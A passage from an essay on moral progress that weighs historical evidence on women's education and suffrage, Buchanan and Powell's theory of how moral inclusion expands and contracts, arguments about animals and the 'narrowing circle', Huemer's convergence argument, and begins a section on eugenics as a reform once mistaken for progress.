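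Even with these faults, the survey was much better evidence than Clarke's. If college regularly ruined women's health, it would be hard to find 705 graduates whose health was on average almost unchanged. The survey did not rule out a smaller effect, or harm confined to very young students. It also met a standard that doctors had set. The Bureau noted that the Medical News had written that individual experience is apt to mislead and that "only large numbers eliminate errors". The Harvard Crimson's *Health of Female Students* presented the figures as refuting the common opinion that hard mental work damages health.

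The survey could not settle the question of fertility. Dewey noted that 37 per cent of the married graduates had no children after an average of 6.2 years of marriage, but added that fertility was falling among all women of their social rank. Nobody had matching figures for similar women who had not gone to college.

### Forecasts about the vote

Some opponents of women's suffrage warned that women with the vote would neglect their children, and others expected quarrels between husbands and wives. A different group thought little would change. As late as 1940, the pollster George Gallup remarked that women would vote "just exactly as they were told the night before" (quoted in Cascio and Shenhav 2020). Others expected women to vote by class, race or origin, which would leave policy much as it was.

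Many suffragists promised better care of children. Women's organisations called their programme "municipal housekeeping" and argued that the city was a larger home that needed women's attention. In 1910 the journalist Rheta Childe Dorr wrote that once men and women shared the work of governing, babies would no longer die from impure milk. She also predicted an end to slums, sweatshops and prostitution, but all three continued.

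American women gained the vote at different times in different states, which made it possible to test some of these forecasts. Wyoming gave women the vote in 1869, and 29 of the 48 states had passed suffrage laws of some kind by the time the Nineteenth Amendment extended the vote to the whole country in 1920. The economist Grant Miller used these differences in timing to study whether suffrage affected children's health. If it did, child deaths should depart from their earlier trend in each state soon after women there could vote, whatever the year. This comparison accounts for medical advances that reached all states at the same time.

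Miller (2008), in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, found that child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent after women gained the vote, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide. Legislators changed how they voted almost at once, and local spending on public health rose sharply. Much of the money paid for door-to-door campaigns that taught families about hygiene. Deaths fell only from infectious childhood diseases that hygiene could prevent, which is better explained by these campaigns than by a general rise in prosperity.

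*Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (2006), an earlier draft of Miller's paper, checks whether the effect could simply reflect progressive states adopting both suffrage and better health policies. Child mortality did not begin to diverge just before the laws passed, and the states' characteristics in 1900 did not predict when they would adopt suffrage. The effect was also similar in states that had chosen suffrage and in states that the Amendment forced to adopt it. This last check is the most persuasive, because states that had refused women the vote were not already moving toward it for the same reasons as the states that chose it.

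Later work supports this, with some qualifications. Bhalotra, Clarke and colleagues (2018) found that after antibiotics arrived, maternal deaths fell further in American states where women had been voting longer. Morgan-Collins (2018) notes that spending on maternity and education rose after suffrage, but that politicians later reversed some of the early gains. The benefits were also unequal. The Dartmouth (2018) describes research finding that childhood exposure to suffrage raised white Southerners' later incomes by 34 per cent, with apparently no clear gain for Black Southerners. Southern states still kept most Black women from voting through poll taxes, literacy tests and intimidation.

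Miller's results count against both the forecast of neglect and the forecast that nothing would change. He didn't measure how mothers treated their children, but widespread neglect should have raised child deaths. The results are much weaker evidence that women had a right to vote. If child mortality had risen by 8 per cent, few people today would conclude that women should have lost the vote, just as nobody proposed taking the vote from men because babies died under governments that men had elected. Suffragists had also appealed to justice, and that argument did not depend on public health.

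Miller published his findings 88 years after the Amendment, so they could not have influenced its passage. Women's war work may have mattered more. Madison Arnsbarger (2023) finds that women's industrial work in the First World War changed opinions about what women were suited for and made congressmen more likely to vote for the Amendment. When the soldiers returned, firms went back to barring married women from jobs. Women had shown they could do the work, but employers still had other reasons for excluding them.

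### Women who opposed the vote

Many women campaigned against getting the vote. In 1889 more than a hundred British women signed "An Appeal Against Female Suffrage", which the novelist Mary Ward helped organise. They supported women's work in education and local charity but thought Parliament dealt with matters, such as war and the empire, whose burden women could not share. American women founded a national association against suffrage in 1911. These women were free to speak, so the fourth mark of vindication, the testimony of the affected, seems to count against reform here, or at least to be divided.

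Counting opinions did not resolve the disagreement. In 1895 Massachusetts held a non-binding referendum, open to women, on letting women vote in local elections. About 23,000 women took part, and more than nine in ten of them voted yes. But the great majority of eligible women stayed away, as antisuffragists had urged, so both sides could cite the turnout and votes as support.

Mill had already tried to explain why more women did not complain. He argued that subject classes usually object first to the abuse of the power over them, not to the power itself. Medieval townspeople and freed serfs asked for limits on the nobles' tyranny but did not claim a share in government. A wife who complained also had to go on living under her husband's authority. These are good reasons not to treat silence as consent, but they don't explain why some women publicly organised against suffrage.

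Some women who campaigned against suffrage had interests that other women lacked. A well-connected woman could influence politicians at dinner, and might see little gain in a vote that her servants would eventually have too. Beatrice Webb, a social researcher who signed the 1889 appeal as Beatrice Potter, later changed sides. She attributed her earlier opposition to never having suffered from the disadvantages of being a woman. This fits the mark of one-way change, since she could say what had misled her.

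### False consciousness and adaptive preferences

Kitcher, who defines justification by an ideal conversation, separates the problem of exclusion from the problem of people accepting their own subordination, which he calls the problem of false consciousness. Women who have absorbed the ideals of a society that confines them may judge themselves by those ideals and see nothing to complain about. This is awkward for his method, because moral inquiry is supposed to begin when someone resents how things are. It can still begin if a few people object, as Wollstonecraft did, but the participants then have to decide how much weight to give the many women who disagree with her.

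Philosophers and economists use the term "adaptive preferences" for a related problem. People may stop wanting what they cannot have, without noticing that this is why they stopped. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, illustrated this in *Sour Grapes* (1983) with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to be content. The economist Amartya Sen cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any widows did, although widows in that society were often badly deprived.

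Sen's example also casts doubt on the 1885 survey. Women who had grown up expecting constant minor illness might have called themselves healthy when a man with the same symptoms would not. Reformers have reason to be careful with the idea of adaptation, because it can also discredit the testimony they rely on.

Unless its use is limited, either idea lets people dismiss any testimony they find inconvenient. If a woman's complaint shows that an arrangement is bad, but her contentment shows only how deeply it has affected her, nothing she says can count in its favour. A traditionalist can likewise dismiss a suffragist as someone whom fashionable books have taught to despise a good life. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes makes a similar objection in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009). People often dismiss disabled people's reports that their lives go well as mere adaptation, and Barnes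 argues that the same reasoning would let them dismiss testimony they ought to believe.

One response is to decide which preferences are suspect by asking what is good for people. A preference for going hungry would be suspect because hunger harms anyone. The philosopher Serene Khader defends a careful version of this view in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), and warns that a woman who gives her food to male relatives may be making the best trade-off available to her. This standard works well for hunger but less well for the vote. Anyone who calls opposition to suffrage suspect because women need political power is assuming the point in dispute.

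A safer approach is to judge a woman's opinion by how she formed it, using evidence that does not depend on what the opinion is. Webb's support for the 1889 appeal against women's suffrage counts for less because, by her own account, she had never felt the disadvantages that other women complained of. A wife's testimony counts for less if her husband could punish her for disagreeing. The same tests apply to suffragists. People's choices once they have both options are also evidence. After 1920 no large movement of American women tried to give up the vote, and since 1980 women have turned out at higher rates than men in presidential elections. People may adapt to a reform, so later contentment does not prove much alone. But a woman who disliked voting could stay at home after the reform, whereas a woman who wanted to vote before it could not do so.

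Antisuffragists replied that the vote would place a new duty on all women and change how men treated them, so no woman could keep the old arrangement for herself. That was a reasonable point about social roles, and letting each woman choose does not fully test it.

### From equal ability to equal rights

Suppose that women can study without falling ill, that they can do industrial work, and that children do not suffer when their mothers vote. It still does not follow that women should have the same rights as men. The argument also needs a moral premise, such as that sex alone is not a good reason for the law to bar people from something they can do.

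Most opponents already accepted something close to this premise for men. In the nineteenth century educated people increasingly held that birth should not decide a man's occupation, and Mill asked why it should decide a woman's. He added that a law forbidding women to do what they cannot do is pointless, because they would fail anyway. Even if women were less able on average, so that fewer of them than men could do some job, that would not be a reason to exclude the women who could.

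Opponents could respond by finding another difference between men and women. Clarke accepted that girls could learn chemistry but objected that it would harm their bodies. Other antisuffragists argued that laws finally rest on physical force, so only those who could fight to uphold them should choose the lawmakers. Men are on average physically stronger, so correcting the facts could not refute this argument. It fails because its defenders did not apply their own principle to men, since old and disabled men kept their votes.

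Equal rights may not require equal ability. According to a newspaper report of an 1851 speech, Sojourner Truth, an American abolitionist who had been enslaved, asked why a woman with a pint of intellect should not have her pint full, even if a man has a quart. Her point was that a person with less ability still has interests and needs some protection against people with more. No state gave men the vote according to their intelligence, so women did not need to prove themselves equally intelligent to claim the vote.

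False beliefs about women's bodies and minds had nevertheless helped a great deal to keep the old order in place. They allowed people to accept equality in principle and still deny it to women, and testing removed that excuse for anyone who had sincerely relied on it. Fuerstein observed that someone who accepted every finding could still prefer a society with separate roles for men and women. To change that person's mind, a reformer would need an argument about what men and women owe each other, which neither Howes's survey nor Miller's mortality figures could supply.

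## The widening moral circle and Buchanan and Powell's theory

The campaigns against slavery and for women's equality won fuller moral standing for people whom others had treated as mattering less. Later movements have made similar demands for foreigners, disabled people and animals, and many writers treat these as stages in a single widening of the moral circle. If the circle widened because people were correcting errors, the trend lends some support to a new claim that would widen it further, but otherwise it lends very little.

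In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give an unusually detailed account of that cause. They call a morality exclusive if it reserves serious concern for members of one's own group, and inclusive to the extent that it extends that concern to outsiders. They try to explain why moralities become more inclusive in some times and places and less so in others.

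### The inclusivist anomaly

Evolutionary accounts of morality usually begin with small bands of foragers in the Pleistocene, the long period of ice ages before farming. Buchanan (2020), in a summary of his later book *Our Moral Fate*, dates the formative conditions to around 400,000 years ago. Bands whose members shared food and supported one another tended to outlast other bands, so natural selection favoured sympathy and loyalty within the group. Strangers competed for the same scarce food, carried unfamiliar diseases and sometimes attacked, so selection also favoured distrust of them.

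On this account, we would expect people to care about their relatives and companions, and to deal fairly with outsiders who have something to offer. But many people now believe that every human being has certain rights, even those who can never return a favour, and some also believe that animals matter for their own sake. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, in a review of Buchanan and Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, adds duties to future generations as another example. Buchanan and Powell argue in a chapter of that book, *The Inclusivist Anomaly and the Limits of Evolutionary Explanation*, that the usual evolutionary account cannot explain these features of modern morality.

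Buchanan and Powell use the anomaly against writers they call evoconservatives, who think that evolved loyalty to the group sets a firm limit on how far the circle can widen. Brownstein and Kelly (2019), in a review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, count Francis Fukuyama and Jonathan Haidt among them. If the limit were that firm, human rights and animal welfare laws should hardly exist.

Buchanan rejects the view, which he attributes to Kitcher among others, that the circle widened simply because trade and travel gave people more partners to cooperate with. Animals can never be partners in human cooperation, and people who believe in human rights think that even someone who can contribute nothing has them.

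### Exclusion as a response to threat

Buchanan and Powell base their model on the water flea. Some species of water flea grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water while developing. This armour slows them down and uses energy, so they do better without it in safe water. Biologists call such a trait adaptively plastic, meaning that whether an organism develops it depends on its surroundings.

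Exclusive morality, on their theory, develops in much the same way. People growing up in a society pick up signs of danger from outsiders, and the more signs there are, the more exclusive their morality tends to become. The signs are ones that went with real danger in the past:

- competition with other groups for scarce resources
- attack or exploitation by outsiders
- infectious disease that outsiders might carry
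- newcomers whose beliefs and habits seem to threaten cooperation within the group.

Exclusion also has disadvantages, because a group that treats all strangers as enemies loses trade, marriage partners and allies. Prehistoric people sometimes had chances to gain from all three, and Buchanan and Powell cite evidence that long-distance trade is older than language. People who could be wary in bad conditions and friendly in good ones would have done better than people who were always hostile. Buchanan and Powell suggest thinking of inclusiveness as a dial rather than a switch, since a society can be more or less inclusive, and can welcome some outsiders while shutting out others.

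They support this picture of prehistory partly with evidence from apes. Chimpanzees live on scattered food and often raid and kill their neighbours, while bonobos have plentiful food and are fairly peaceful. Humans are equally related to both, so we cannot tell from this comparison alone which of them early humans resembled. But bonobos also have smaller skulls and teeth and shorter faces than their relatives, as domesticated animals often do. This suggests that bonobos became peaceful after their line split from that of chimpanzees, and that the common ancestor of all three species was more like a chimpanzee. Buchanan and Powell conclude that early humans probably lived in sharply divided groups.

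The theory can still hold if that is wrong. If the earliest humans lived in tiny, isolated families, they could have been friendly to everyone they met, since nearly everyone would have been kin. Cultures would later have taught people to exclude strangers as groups grew and came into conflict. Either way, humans today would have inherited the capacity both to include strangers and to exclude them.

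Unlike water fleas, humans also learn about outsiders from what other people tell them. This lets them learn about dangers without being harmed first, but it also means that false warnings can make their morality less inclusive.

Buchanan and Powell draw three predictions from the model. Inclusive morality is a "luxury good", likely to be widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions of prehistory. It will shrink if those conditions return, or if enough people believe they have. Ordinary biases, combined with poor sources of information, can produce that belief when there is no danger, especially if powerful people want to spread it.

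Safety makes inclusion possible but doesn't guarantee it. In his later book, Buchanan adds that once human groups had more than they needed to reproduce successfully, they were free to adopt moralities that did nothing for their survival. To use this freedom, they still needed other things, including mass literacy and a culture in which people expected to give one another reasons.

### Evidence from disease, markets and history

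As evidence, Buchanan and Powell cite the evolutionary psychologists Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill, who found that xenophobic and authoritarian attitudes are more common where people face more parasites and infections. But neighbouring societies often share both their diseases and their customs, so comparisons between societies contain fewer independent cases than they appear to.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues used an experiment called the ultimatum game to compare societies. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger, and neither gets anything if the stranger rejects the offer. People from societies with developed markets were much more likely to offer a fair share than people from societies without them. Buchanan and Powell take this as evidence that moral responses to strangers depend on the conditions in which people grow up. That seems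 right, but the experiment concerns people who might do business with one another. Someone can divide money fairly with a stranger without believing that all strangers, let alone pigs, have rights.

Broad movements against slavery and for animals arose only after productivity began to rise in Britain and western Europe in the mid-eighteenth century. Racist and xenophobic behaviour tends to increase in severe economic downturns. People in war zones and failed states hold more tightly to their own group and trust others less. Outbreaks of deadly disease, such as Ebola, have led people far from the danger to support unusually harsh policies toward foreigners.

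Some Jains, Hindus and Buddhists practised vegetarianism long before any society was rich by modern standards. Buchanan and Powell reply that this did not lead to widespread legal reform of the modern kind, and that these vegetarians may have wanted to escape the cycle of rebirth rather than to protect animals. But the point about motives would also apply to abolition, since many of the Dissenters who fought slavery feared divine punishment, and Buchanan and Powell still count abolition as a gain in inclusion.

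The American South poses the opposite problem for the theory, since it remained fairly exclusive after it had become fairly safe. Buchanan and Powell attribute this to its early settlers, many of whom were herders from lawless regions where a man needed a reputation for violence to keep his animals. Their descendants kept this code of honour after they had stopped needing it. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can explain any safe but exclusive society as a result of slow cultural change.

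### How the circle shrinks again

For a forager, mistaking a dangerous stranger for a harmless one could be fatal, while the opposite mistake usually meant only a lost opportunity. Selection would therefore have favoured people who erred toward fear. Buchanan and Powell connect this with research on how people think about groups. The psychologist Lawrence Hirschfeld found that young children sort people into kinds and assume that members of each kind share a hidden nature. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie adds that when one member of another group does something violent, people readily conclude that the whole group is violent, but they do not generalise in the same way from a stranger's kindness.

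Propagandists exploit these habits. The Nazis portrayed Jews as a bacillus and as plague-carrying rats, and those who incited the Rwandan genocide called Tutsis cockroaches. Such images provoke the same fear and disgust as disease, and they also weaken the inhibition against harming a fellow human being. Persecution can then seem to confirm the lie, because people forced into filthy, overcrowded ghettos fall ill more often, and their persecutors point to the illness as proof that they are a danger.

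A manual for schoolteachers in Nazi Germany told them to teach the Golden Rule, but to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades. The Germantown settlers had used the same rule to argue against slavery in 1688. Even a good moral principle therefore gives little protection once people accept a false account of who it covers. Buchanan and Powell also see dehumanising propaganda as a sign of earlier progress, because propagandists would need to call people vermin only if their audience already thought that people deserved some consideration simply for being human.

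Even if the theory is broadly right, safe people might judge better, or they might only find it easier to be generous. Buchanan and Powell favour the first explanation. They cite research linking exclusive attitudes with dogmatism and fear of uncertainty, and argue that people in this state are less willing to examine their assumptions and less likely to notice that their beliefs conflict. If so, conclusions reached in safety deserve more trust than those reached under threat.

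This is convincing when the threat was imaginary, as it was with the Jews of Germany. But comfort can mislead people too. Someone with a secure job and a good hospital nearby may dismiss a poorer neighbour's fears because he doesn't share the danger. So if a moral change happened in safe conditions, that is only mild evidence in its favour. It is more useful to ask whether the danger used to justify exclusion was real, which is usually a factual question.

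### More than one kind of progress

Buchanan and Powell treat inclusion as one of several kinds of moral progress. They call their conception pluralistic, meaning that no single measure covers every kind. People also make progress when they comply better with moral rules that are already valid, or when they act from better motives. Another kind is "de-moralization", their term for ceasing to condemn something harmless, such as masturbation.

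Buchanan and Powell's conception of moral progress is also provisional. People in the past were often wrong about morality, and people today have the same biases, so any present list of what counts as progress may contain mistakes. This holds even if there are timeless moral truths, because nobody has good reason to think that our generation has found them all. Buchanan and Powell also allow that the idea of progress may become stricter. If societies learn to reform themselves without violence, people may one day refuse to count changes won by avoidable bloodshed as progress.

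An obvious objection is that such a conception is too thin to judge anything by. Buchanan and Powell reply partly by describing conditions that make judgments about progress more reliable. The people judging should have good factual information, hear from those who disagree, know how moral rules have changed before, and take steps against predictable bias. Like Anderson, they think large inequalities of power distort judgment. As an example, they cite a letter by an aristocrat in pre-revolutionary France, which Alexis de Tocqueville quoted. She writes to her daughter as a loving grandmother, then remarks with approval that the authorities have tortured one local tax protester to death and hanged thirteen others.

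This kind of equality is itself in dispute, so a defender of hierarchy might accuse Buchanan and Powell of choosing judges who will agree with them. Their partial answer, close to Wollstonecraft's and Mill's, is that a society that bars people from education and skilled work has little evidence of what those people could do. A judge in a more equal society has better evidence of their abilities, whatever her values, but this will not persuade someone who simply values rank.

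### Consistency reasoning and concern for animals

Consistency is one of the seven marks of vindication, and it plays a large part in arguments about animals. In consistency reasoning, as the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe it, people discover that they have judged two similar cases differently and then revise one of the judgments. This reasoning starts from reactions to particular cases, so a person can do it without any moral theory.

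Suppose a woman would be horrified to see a dog kept for life in a cage too small to turn round in, but buys pork from a farm that keeps sows in such cages. A friend asks her what the difference is. She might say that dogs are cleverer, but pigs are also clever, and she doesn't think it would be all right to cage a stupid dog. She might say that she is fond of dogs, but she wouldn't accept a stranger's lack of fondness as an excuse for tormenting hers. If she finds no difference that she would accept in other cases, she has to change her mind about one of the animals.

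The reasoning does not determine which judgment she should change. She could decide that the sow's suffering matters, or that she had been sentimental about the dog. Most people would keep the judgment they are surer of, probably the one about the dog, but that choice depends on their confidence, which could have been different.

Defenders of meat-eating can also propose that only beings who can reason and take on duties have moral standing. Critics answer that infants and some severely disabled people can't do these things either, and hardly anyone would treat them as food. The defender may then say that moral standing depends on being human. Both sides may now agree about all the facts, and each may be consistent. They still disagree about whether species is morally relevant, which consistency alone can't settle.

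Buchanan accepts that consistency reasoning helped widen the moral circle, but denies that it can explain the change by itself. People have always been able to reason this way, yet large numbers of them have done so about slaves and animals only recently. Consistency reasoning can also support exclusion if people start from false beliefs about which traits matter or who has them. A slaveholder who thought Africans were incapable of governing themselves could treat them as he treated children and see no inconsistency.

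Campaigners for animals have therefore both appealed to people's sympathy and tried to change their factual beliefs. They show films from factory farms, laboratories and slaughterhouses, and publicise research on animals' capacity to feel pain and fear. Buchanan and Powell find this case especially encouraging because the pressure came from outside the group that was suffering.

That also weakens the case for vindication. Enslaved people escaped, rebelled and published their stories, but no animal can confirm that its advocates have understood it. Observers have to rely on behaviour and physiology, and bias can affect how they interpret both. Powell, Mikhalevich and Buchanan (2021) argue in *How the Moral Community Evolves* that the biases behind moral exclusion have also influenced scientific and philosophical research on animal minds. Advocates could be biased too, by reading human feelings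 into creatures that lack them. So there is a good case that concern for animals has the mark of consistency and a growing case that it has the mark of corrected facts, but it can have the testimony of the affected only indirectly.

### Whether the theory explains enough

Buchanan and Powell may have conceded the evoconservatives' main point while arguing against them. If people become inclusive only when they are safe and prosperous, then appeals to inclusion will fail where outsiders most need protection, in wars, famines and epidemics. An evoconservative could accept all of the plasticity model and still say that human nature makes inclusion unrealistic in those conditions.

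Buchanan and Powell would answer that people can change these conditions. Medicine reduces disease, better farming reduces scarcity, and courts and markets let strangers deal with one another safely. This is a fair reply over several decades, but it offers little to a refugee today. Institutions may help her more than attempts to widen people's sympathy. An official who has to process asylum claims by fixed rules can protect someone he dislikes, and these rules can keep working when the public is frightened, if the government enforces them.

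A second difficulty is that the absence of threat seems to explain tolerance better than it explains equality. A person who no longer fears foreigners may trade with them, or ignore them, without thinking that they matter as much as his neighbours. Buchanan and Powell acknowledge this, noting that favouritism toward one's own group varies less than hostility to outsiders, and that good relations between groups may rest on self-interest alone. To explain the move from tolerance to human rights, they rely on what they call open-ended normativity, the capacity to state, criticise and change the rules one has been following.

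Gibbard agrees that moral reflection had effects but doubts that the term explains much. People can revise their rules for the worse as easily as for the better, so a full explanation would have to show why some criticisms persuade people and others do not. He doesn't think anyone can explain that yet. Brownstein and Kelly object that Buchanan and Powell put too much weight on explicit reasoning. They think the conditions for abolition and human rights developed over thousands of years, as customs and institutions that nobody had designed for the purpose spread. On either view, the plasticity model is much more useful for explaining when people are likely to listen to an argument for inclusion than for judging whether the argument is good.

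The British political philosopher John Gray was more hostile in The New York Review of Books in 2019. He accused Buchanan and Powell of treating the values of American academic liberals as the high point of human morality. He wrote that progress may mean some economic security for workers who have lost their livelihoods to globalisation, and that in many countries it may mean an end to extreme poverty. He pointed out that earlier writers used evolution just as confidently to support unrestrained capitalism, Soviet planning and a hierarchy of races.

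Some of these objections do not apply. Buchanan and Powell say they use evolution to explain inclusion, not to justify it, and that progress also takes other forms. Someone who thinks ending poverty in distant countries matters most also includes distant people in the moral circle, so he disagrees with Buchanan and Powell more about priorities than about the circle's size.

Gray makes a stronger point when he asks why inclusion is good. Buchanan and Powell reply that people who believe in unequal basic status have to justify the inequality, and Gray objects that this merely restates a presumption of equality. He also cites T. H. Huxley, Darwin's Victorian defender, who argued that cruel feelings evolved just as kind ones did, so evolution gives no reason to prefer either. On Buchanan and Powell's model, humans evolved to be exclusive in some conditions and inclusive in others. Both tendencies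 are natural, so people need some other reason to prefer one.

Brownstein and Kelly add that inclusion may also bring losses. They cite a study of about 1.5 million people in 166 countries, which found that strong social relationships are almost necessary for being very happy. The markets and large institutions that made strangers safer to deal with may also have weakened families, neighbourhoods and other close ties. Brownstein and Kelly don't think inclusion and close ties must conflict, but they think an account of moral progress should count such losses.

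### Beings that have dropped out of the circle

Perhaps the moral circle only seems to have widened because people overlook those who have fallen out of it. The essayist Gwern lists many of them in *The Narrowing Circle*. Ancient Greeks and Romans consulted gods on matters of state, fed them, gave them treasure and feared to offend them. Many societies honoured sacred places and animals. The dead received offerings from their descendants and could control property long after they died, whereas modern people have dug up Egyptian mummies to make paint and fuel. Gwern also includes fetuses, whose protection has varied greatly between periods, and prisoners.

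The usual reply is that people dropped the gods from the circle because they stopped believing in them. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that people who no longer burn witches have not become kinder if they have merely stopped believing that witches exist. By the same reasoning, a person who stops sacrificing to Zeus because he no longer believes in Zeus has not become less caring. Gwern objects that this reply lets defenders of moral progress define away every counterexample, by counting each new member of the circle as a gain and saying that each former member was never there.

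The complaint is partly right. If there are no gods, neglecting them harms no one, and the change is one of factual belief. The dead are a harder case because they did exist and have wishes, and no discovery has settled the moral question of whether a person can be wronged after death. Much of the argument about fetuses is over which facts matter, such as species, sentience or dependence on the mother, so neither side can claim that science has simply corrected the other.

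No such explanation applies to prisoners, since everyone agrees that they exist, are human and can suffer. Gwern cites an estimate that at least 50,000 American men wake up in solitary confinement every day, and a Justice Department estimate of 216,000 victims of sexual abuse in detention in 2008. The use of torture by courts has also risen and fallen more than once. In parts of northern Europe it was rare before Roman rule, common under it, rare again afterwards, and common again when early modern states revived Roman law. Those states later abolished it.

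The treatment of animals is evidence both for and against a widening moral circle. Laws against cruelty have spread, but so has factory farming, often in the same rich and secure countries. Gwern notes that medieval courts sometimes tried rats and insects and acquitted them, and that the Nazis were great lovers of animals. The Nazi example shows that concern for animals and concern for people can move in opposite directions.

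The fact that a claim would widen the moral circle therefore does little to support it. Restoring the old rights of the dead would also widen the circle. The case for the great reforms was that particular reasons for exclusion had turned out to be false or inconsistent, and this has to be shown separately for each new candidate.

### Huemer's argument from convergence

Gwern's cases also bear on Michael Huemer's argument that history supports moral realism. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), Huemer defines liberalism broadly, as recognising the moral equality of persons, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion, and collects evidence that the world has been moving toward it. In the primitive societies for which he has estimates, other people caused 10 to 30 per cent of all deaths. Europe's yearly murder rate fell from about 35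 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3. Every country has outlawed slavery. There were no real democracies by modern standards in 1800, and about half of all countries were democracies when he wrote.

Huemer thinks that opponents of realism cannot explain this. Genes change too slowly to account for shifts such as the decline of racism since the 1960s. If the end of slavery, the spread of women's suffrage and the decline of torture each had a separate economic explanation, it would be a remarkable coincidence that they all fit one moral outlook. He thinks the simplest explanation is that this outlook is correct and people have slowly been discovering that it is.

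Huemer's mechanism requires only that a few people in each generation be slightly less biased than their contemporaries and notice some of their society's errors. In the seventeenth century, for example, John Locke argued for toleration between religions but refused to extend it to atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's view, later reformers could take the next step. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they reason better than their opponents and often hold influential positions. Unlike Luco, he does not say that injustice causes anything. On his account, if moral beliefs tend to become more accurate and slavery is unjust, then its eventual rejection was predictable.

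Buchanan and Powell's theory offers an alternative explanation that Huemer's coincidence argument does not rule out. If disease, poverty and fear all harden attitudes through the same mechanism, relief from them could soften attitudes on many subjects at once, producing changes that look like a single outlook.

Huemer considers a similar hypothesis, that the same genes produce illiberal beliefs in hard conditions and liberal beliefs in good ones. He objects that humans were almost always poor, so evolution had no chance to prepare them for prosperity, and that aristocrats in the past were rich and safe but rarely liberal. Buchanan and Powell can answer the first objection because the mechanism they propose responds to danger from outsiders, which did vary in prehistory, and not to modern wealth. On the second, they hold that safety is necessary but not sufficient, and the letter that Tocqueville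 quoted shows how extreme inequality can destroy a comfortable person's sympathy. These answers are reasonable, but they again make the theory more flexible and so harder to test.

Huemer also compares moral convergence with the agreement among astronomers in Japan, Egypt, France and Venezuela about the age of the Earth. Astronomers can check one another's measurements, but many governments gave up slavery because Britain pressed them to, and European empires and their successors spread laws and schools as well as armies. Counting countries therefore greatly exaggerates the number of independent judgments, which weakens the mark of independent convergence.

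Huemer also says it is hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved away from liberalism. But the long-run record on torture and the treatment of American prisoners suggest that he has chosen favourable examples. The influence of reformers supports his case less than he thinks, because well-placed writers can spread mistaken views as effectively as correct ones.

His best point is that liberal beliefs often oppose the biases we would expect. Evolution and culture both encourage people to think their own group superior, so when members of a powerful group give up that belief, bias is a less likely explanation. This supports some liberal conclusions more than others, since it applies to a planter who frees his slaves but not to a poor man who demands the vote for himself and stands to gain from it.

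### Other explanations, and what opinion surveys add

Hopster, in *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2020), accepts that there seems to have been a global shift toward broadly liberal values but argues that moral anti-realism explains it better. An anti-realist can point out that industrialising societies come to face similar problems, that people copy the customs of rich and powerful countries, and that consistency reasoning can extend a value people already hold to new cases. These processes could occur whether or not there are moral facts, so a realist could accept the same history and add that some of them led people to the truth.

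The trend may also be less uniform than Huemer supposed. In *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared 76 countries using World Values Survey data on moral and social attitudes from 1981 to 2022. They found that values had grown further apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest.

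This counts against any claim that the world has recently been converging on liberal values. It is weaker evidence against a common direction, because countries moving the same way at different speeds also grow further apart for a time. Huemer could say that the West is merely ahead and that convergence may take centuries, but that would make his prediction almost impossible to test within anyone's lifetime. Divergence also proves no more than convergence did about which moral views are true. Two countries may disagree because one of them is mistaken, and a survey of their opinions cannot show which.

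Pontus Strimling and his colleagues studied change within one country in *The Connection between Moral Positions and Moral Arguments Drives Opinion Change* (2019). They looked at which kinds of argument people connect with each side of a moral issue. Arguments about harm and fairness appeal to both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity appeal mainly to conservatives. The researchers therefore predicted that positions better supported by harm and fairness arguments than their opposites would gain ground among both groups, and that a greater advantage would mean faster gains. Their predictions closely matched 44 years of American polling.

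This result is better evidence about why claims win than the dates on which countries changed their laws. If opinion only followed fashion or power, the type of argument behind a position should not predict its success so well. The result also bears on Bernard Williams's doubt about whether the two sides in a moral dispute share any aim. If both sides care about avoiding harm and being fair, a position can win by standards its opponents already accept, which is close to the sort of argument Charles Taylor recommended.

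But the model is based on the arguments that people find relevant, whether or not those arguments are sound. A false claim that some group is dangerous is also an argument about harm, and Buchanan and Powell's examples show how persuasive such claims can be. Researchers might use Strimling's method to predict that a new moral claim will be popular in thirty years, but they would still have to find out whether the harm it describes is real.

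## Eugenics, a reform once counted as progress

The seven marks come from successful reforms that most people now admire. Someone who studies only such cases cannot tell whether a mark indicates a good reform or just a popular one, because bad reforms may have had it too. This problem is called survivorship bias. LSE's *Moral progress* notes that philosophers writing on the subject mostly look back at changes that people across the political spectrum accept, such as abolition and universal suffrage. An opinion piece, American Compass' *These Progressive Ideas Flopped. They're Still Dangerous*, criticizes the popular belief that history bends toward justice on the same grounds.

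The marks therefore need a control case, a reform that thoughtful people once took for moral progress and later generations condemned, such as eugenics, the attempt to improve human populations by influencing who has children. If eugenics would have passed the test in its own day, the test can pass moral claims that people later judge wrong (false positives). A reviewer in the New Statesman (2022) wrote that the reversal should unsettle progressives today, who cannot be sure that their own understanding of progress will last any better.

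### The laws and the people they affected

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Allen explains in *Eugenics and Modern Biology* (2011) that most eugenicists thought heredity largely determined intelligence, criminality, alcoholism and poverty. They also believed that people with bad traits were having more children than people with good ones, and that society would slowly deteriorate as a result.

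In 1907 Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law, which applied to certain people in state custody. In 1912 Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, welcomed more than 800 people to the First International Eugenics Congress in London. The following year Parliament allowed the authorities to confine "feeble-minded" people indefinitely, though not to sterilise them. "Feeble-minded" was a loose term for people whom doctors or officials considered mentally slow.

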